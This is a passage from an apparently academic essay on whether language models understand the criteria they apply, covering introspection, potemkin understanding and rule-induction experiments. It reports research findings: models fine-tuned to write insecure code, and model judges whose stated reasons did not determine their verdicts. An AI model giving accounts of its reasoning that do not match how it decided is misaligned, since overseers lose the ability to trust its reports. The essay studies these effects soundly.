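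Researchers would do better to look for the steps that lead to the verdict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that reproduce a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. "It counts corners" and "it counts edges" predict the same verdict for every clean figure, but they predict different steps. Researchers could use pictures with a smudged corner or a faint edge to train separate probes for the number of corners and the number of edges detected, then lower each number from three to two inside the network. If only the change to the corner count altered the verdict, the network would be using the corner count. Current methods seem capable of this in a simple enough network.

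That would show which property the network sorts by, but not that it thinks of the figures as triangular. With a language model, researchers might change what it associates with "triangular" and see whether its associations with "trilateral" change too. But a change to "cheese" can also fail to carry over to "fromage", even though they seem to be two words for one concept. Herrmann and Levinstein would treat some differences of this kind as a failure of coherence, since rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the belief we extract from it.

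Whether researchers can distinguish two properties also depends on how they describe contents. If Chalmers's log recorded only the set of possible worlds in which a proposition is true, "this figure is triangular" and "this figure is trilateral" would be the same entry. He starts from the standard view that propositions are built out of concepts, which would allow two entries. To justify two, researchers would have to find separate states for reasoning about angles and about sides, and show that the model uses each for that reasoning whatever words or language it receives.

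## Do AI systems understand the criteria they apply?

Researchers can ask a language model what criterion it is applying, which they can't do with the quarry machine. They can also give it a rule and test whether the model follows it. Some models can follow a rule without being able to state it, while others state a rule correctly but don't apply it. Whether either failure is evidence against understanding depends on what understanding is.

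### Four accounts of understanding

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements for 1 second, 2 seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding is just doing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But EQUATION can give an answer for 2.5 seconds (about 31 metres), for which the table has no entry.

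According to the philosopher James Woodward, understanding how something works means being able to answer questions like "What if things had been different?" EQUATION can calculate what would have happened if the object had fallen for longer, but it can calculate what would have happened on the Moon only if it can change the value of *g*. A system that understood "accept red stones" in this sense could identify what would have to change for a rejected stone to pass, and which of yesterday's stones would have passed under a different rule.

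The philosopher Alison Hills, writing mainly about moral understanding, holds that understanding why a verdict is right requires a command of the reasons for it. Someone who has this can follow an explanation of the verdict, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. A worker who met this standard could explain that the quarry needs red stones because they contain iron, and would know what to do with a painted stone.

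Woodward and Hills define understanding by what someone can do, but other accounts define it by what a system has inside it. For Freeborn, this is an internal model that tracks real regularities. EQUATION does well on these accounts because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP only lists instances of it. But an internal model that doesn't influence behaviour doesn't seem to be enough. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it.

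Some philosophers add that understanding must be conscious. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to give her a deeper, or perhaps different, grasp of this. If this grasp depends on experience, a system without experience lacks it, however well it performs. Testing a system's verdicts or explanations cannot settle whether it has experiences, so experimenters mostly study abilities.

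### Rules that a model follows but can't state

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models strings of five words or numbers to label "True" or "False". The right label depended on a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". If every string were in lower case, nothing would show whether "DOG" counted as "dog". To settle such questions, the researchers added altered strings with capitals, misspellings or extra spaces. They accepted that a model might still be using a different rule that gave the same labels, such as "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is an invented word that never appears in the strings.

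In one experiment, researchers gave models labelled examples in the prompt but no special training. On the three rules each model applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, GPT-3 7%, and Curie, a smaller model, 1%. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3 until it correctly labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings for ten rules. When asked to state those rules in its own words, it failed in all 200 trials, even though the prompt still contained labelled examples. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten rules.

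GPT-3 did somewhat better when it only had to choose between two statements of the rule. It beat chance on about half of the rules before the further training and on nine of the ten afterward, so part of its difficulty may have been producing an explanation. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. The models are also old, since the researchers who tested them had finished most of the work by June 2023.

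GPT-4's success doesn't show that it knew anything about itself. The examples were in its prompt, so it could have worked out the rule by reading them, as a person could. Fine-tuning gives a better test, because a model can't reread its training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in certain ways without describing the behaviour to them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that some of the models could then describe it unprompted. One that had learned from examples of insecure code could say that the code it wrote was insecure.

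This effect takes surprisingly little to produce. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, induced it with the smallest version of a standard fine-tuning method. They also reproduced nearly all of what the fine-tuning had done by adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's activity. But the ability didn't appear everywhere, and each task had a separate representation.

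A possible explanation is that the model already had a state for insecure code from its original training, and fine-tuning made this state more active. The state could then cause both the bad code and the admission, somewhat like the peg in Davies's adding machine, which is a single cause of many outputs. This would also explain why a model might report a habit that already has a name more easily than an arbitrary rule about strings.

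*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes that a model's description of its decisions is faithful if the same internal computation produces both the decisions and the description. Researchers can test for this without interpreting what the model writes. In the study, faithful reports lagged far behind good decisions during training and then emerged suddenly. A model can therefore apply a criterion well for a long time without being able to report it.

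Models' reports can also be partly right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is generally sceptical, but it singles out one carefully controlled experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly assigned weights. For example, a model might learn to give a lot of weight to a flat's size and very little to its price. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, the answers correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights, and their answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers asked about the weights in a separate conversation, so the fine-tuned models couldn't have worked them out by looking back at their choices.

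Fine-tuning might still have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which they recalled without monitoring how they decide. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to. Whether a model recalls or monitors matters a great deal for introspection, but less for understanding a criterion. A man who knows from his optician that he confuses red with green can still allow for it when he buys a tie. However, a stored fact may stay the same when the criterion changes.

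### What current models can put into words

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, in a text game where a warrior has to defeat a guardian whose class and role determine which weapon will work. In one version, the class fixes the weapon's size and the role fixes its colour, so only a colossal grey weapon defeats a guardian who is a ranger and a berserker. Nobody tells the model the rule, but it can read accounts of earlier fights that contain enough information to work it out. Many earlier tests, as *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out, didn't check that their examples fitted only one rule, so a model could fail for stating a different rule that fitted them equally well.

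The researchers scored how well each model stated the rule and, separately, how efficiently it won. If trying every option would take *n* attempts and the model wins on attempt *t*, its efficiency is (*n*/*t* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With nine options, a win scores 1 on the first attempt, 0.25 on the third and 0 on the ninth.

Models that were better at stating the rules also tended to win more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 among people. People who missed the rule generally couldn't win efficiently, but some models that scored near zero for stating it did better than those people. The researchers attribute some of this to copying, since a model can try a weapon that worked in an earlier fight.

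Copying doesn't fully explain these results. Zheng and colleagues varied how many accounts GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B could read. In several versions of the game, efficiency rose until the accounts contained just enough information to determine the rule, then levelled off even when the researchers doubled the number of accounts. A model that only copied should have kept improving past that point. In one version, however, efficiency rose and fell with the chance of guessing right by copying, which suggests that the models hadn't found the rule at all.

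People beat the strongest model by an average of 13% on efficient success and 30% on stating the rule. However, only seven people took part, and the six models were small or openly available, not the most capable of 2026. The results show that a current model can win without being able to state the rule, but they are weak evidence of how often the best models do so.

### Rules that a model states but doesn't follow

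Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku. The paper calls a minimal set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers all of them correctly must have interpreted the concept correctly. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the legendary sham villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept.

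The same reasoning applies to the quarry. A few well-chosen stones are enough to test a new worker, because she would consider only a handful of rules. They may not be enough to test a machine that could be using any of the 64 rules that fit the record.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify, produce and edit examples of the same concepts. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the mistake when asked about it.

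The reported failure rates, counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly, were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing. The models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, but guessing gets half of them right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. The objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates. According to the paper, the researchers doubled only the classification rate, so the models failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

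The post's other, more serious criticism is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. They give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, and the failed rhyme is a convincing one. But some of the classification questions asked whether Reddit comments showed a particular psychological bias, and a student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well get some of those wrong. Teachers often meet pupils who can recite a definition but do little with it. The researchers partly answer this by also requiring several correct classifications before they credit a model with the concept. Models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to succeed on further questions.

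They also tested whether the models misunderstood a concept consistently, as with the eight-syllable haiku, or had conflicting ideas of it. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. In a second test, a model wrote and answered new questions about a concept, then graded the answers. The table gives the share of verdicts that conflicted with what the model had intended to write, without the doubling.

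| Model | Conflicts over its own examples | Conflicts over its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude-3.5 | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |

The two tests don't seem to measure the same thing, since Claude did very badly on the first and better than any other model on the second. A model that rejects its own answer may also have made a slip rather than misunderstood the concept. In one case, Claude wrote that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, then marked this answer wrong. The answer was correct, because the children of brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. It is hard to tell whether Claude misunderstood what third cousins are or lost count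 of the generations, which people do too.

*PotARCin* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by having models state their rules as computer programs. The tasks are puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Researchers can run a model's program and compare the results with the model's other answers. When a model wrote a correct program but gave another answer that was wrong, the program's output matched that answer only 21.1% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17.1% on another.

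These percentages show that most of the mistakes didn't come from consistently applying a mistaken rule. The five models had written down the right rule and then given answers that contradicted it. The percentages don't measure how often the models go wrong, because they cover only wrong answers, which a perfectly correct program would never match.

Acting on a rule can be harder than stating what it requires. In the warrior game, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy at naming the right weapon was about 10 percentage points higher than its score for winning with it. For procedures, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon, the gap was 27 points. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of acting, because a slow win counts for less than a full success. Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, did better at procedures when it could act them out.

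### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A person who understands carrying can learn to add in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. Someone who has only memorised ordinary sums will answer 62. Changing a familiar rule can show whether someone is applying a method or repeating its usual results.

In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more. It replied that they weigh the same, and added that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. The usual riddle compares a pound of feathers with a pound of lead, and Roitblat found thousands of web pages with that version but only one with his. He concludes that the wording of the familiar riddle controlled the answer. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two",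 although they know that the ark was Noah's.

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) shows that newer models can still fall back on what is usual. Models had to work out features of a language's grammar, such as word order, from sentences in that language. When they couldn't recognise the language and recall facts about it, they tended to give the answer that is right for most languages. The models weren't given the rule, so they failed to find an unusual rule rather than to apply one. The study recommends pairing its test with one that states the rule, so that researchers can tell which step goes wrong.

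Models seem to handle unfamiliar words better than unfamiliar patterns. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in their game with invented ones, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as before, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better on some tasks. If these models had relied on associations with words like "berserker", the change should have made them do worse.

### Do model judges follow the principles they cite?

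A reward model gives only a score, but a language model used as a judge can also give reasons. Developers often give such a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. The judge may mention every criterion in its explanation and still base its verdict on something else.

*Tampered ML* (2026) gave models pairs of machine learning research proposals, and the researchers had introduced a flaw into one proposal in each pair. The models often preferred the flawed proposal, though in many of these cases they seemed to know the relevant principle. Some cited a real principle of good method but applied it in the wrong setting or the wrong direction. Others criticised both proposals without working out which flaw mattered most, or treated detail as a sign of rigour. Some identified the flaw in one setting or ordering and defended the opposite view in another.

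If a model's stated reasons change when the two proposals are presented in the opposite order, those reasons probably didn't determine the verdict. This is indirect evidence about rubrics, since a model judge might follow explicit instructions more closely than the general principles it mentions. But it suggests that developers shouldn't take a judge's explanation as proof that it used the criteria they gave it.

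Language models can judge well when the rubric is narrow. Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the correct rule and used it to score the models' statements of the hidden rule from 0 to 2. Two people also scored 99 of the statements. Qwen agreed with each of them (0.84 and 0.79) about as closely as they agreed with each other (about 0.80), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

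Even this doesn't show that the judge was following the rubric, because longer statements of the rule might usually be better. Researchers could test whether it was by giving the judge long statements of the wrong rule, or by changing the rubric and seeing whether the scores change.

### How well do people report their criteria?

People also give reasons that can't have been the real ones. In choice-blindness experiments, a participant picks one of two options, such as photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps it for the other. Many participants don't notice, and explain why they preferred the option they had rejected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the experimenters could tell these explanations were wrong only because they had an independent record of the original choice.

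People may not always make up their reasons afterwards. They may be able to report what they attended to and still be wrong about how it affected them. A worker may truthfully say that she looked at a stone's colour without knowing whether the colour determined her choice. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the evidence against self-reports came from groups. Even if shoppers as a group favour the item on the right, a particular shopper may be correct when she says that its position made no difference to her. This objection has less force for language models, because researchers can give the same model the same question again with one thing changed.

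According to *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), some models learn logical rules from examples about as well as people do. A model's inability to state the rule doesn't by itself show that its success differs in kind from ours, since native speakers can't state most of the rules of their grammar either. But by Evans's standard, speakers' tacit knowledge of those rules falls short of understanding. A model that can label strings correctly but can't say how, or do anything else with the rule, seems to be in the same position.

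### What can sceptics and defenders explain?

Language researchers were almost evenly split in a 2022 survey on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 respondents, 51% thought it could and 49% disagreed (discussed in Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023, *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*).

Roitblat, like Titus, thinks that language models capture only statistical relations among words, because engineers designed and trained them to predict the next word. He compares two people who pass the bar exam with the same score, one who knows the law from studying it and one who only memorised the answers. He also points out that if a model's only data were two sentences, identical except that one ended in "won" and the other in "lost", the two words would seem to mean nearly the same thing.

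If this view is right, we would expect cases like Potemkin failures, the riddle about feathers and BERT. BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments, but Mitchell and Krakauer report that it did no better than guessing once researchers removed the correlations between certain words, such as "not", and the right answers.

Other results are harder for Roitblat to explain. If the network trained on Othello moves had only learned which moves tend to follow which, changing the part of its internal state corresponding to one square shouldn't have made it play as if the board were different. It is also unclear why word statistics alone would lead a model trained on insecure code to say that its code is insecure, when nothing in that training described the code. If Roitblat replied that these are just more complicated statistical relations, then being statistical would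 no longer be a reason to deny that a model understands, because the relations would do much of what an internal model is supposed to do.

The reply to Titus applies to Roitblat too, since we can't tell how a trained system works just from what its training rewarded. Millière and Buckner call overlooking this the *redescription fallacy*, and add that chatbots typically have further training with aims other than predicting words. But avoiding the fallacy doesn't show that any given model understands anything. To find that out, we still have to study the trained model.

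Defenders of machine understanding usually say it comes in degrees. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if an internal feature connects the different ways in which something can appear, as a feature for complaints might connect an angry letter with a polite one. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure that links them, for instance adding numbers instead of recalling sums. Beckmann and Queloz think language models show some signs of all three, but that this understanding is still very different from ours, partly because models often use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task.

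Freeborn's hypothesis of *fractured understanding* fits the failures well. He argues that neural networks often learn many fragments that work locally instead of a few general principles. A model could have one fragment for defining a rhyme scheme and another for writing verse, with little to keep them consistent. He developed the account for neural networks in general and says that language models need separate treatment, so applying it to potemkins goes beyond his claims.

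This hypothesis may explain too much. If researchers can attribute every success to a fragment of understanding and every failure to a gap between fragments, no result could count against it. To test it, they would have to find the fragments inside a model and use them to predict which new questions the model will get wrong. Freeborn does rule out understanding in a system that has only memorised its training data.

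Potemkins are most awkward for accounts that define understanding by abilities, because in people these abilities usually come together. Hills can say that a model that explains a rule but can't apply it lacks understanding, just as a person who couldn't apply it would. But someone who counts each ability separately has to say that the model partly understands, and then it isn't clear what we can infer from a correct explanation. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that models may have a new, nonhuman form of understanding, for which human exams are the wrong test. Even if they are right, a company that uses a model to find complaints still needs to know whether it reaches its verdicts by the criterion it states.

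A sceptic who thinks that understanding requires consciousness can accept all of these results, as well as any future success. Because no result of this kind would count against the sceptic's view, the models' failures are not evidence for it.
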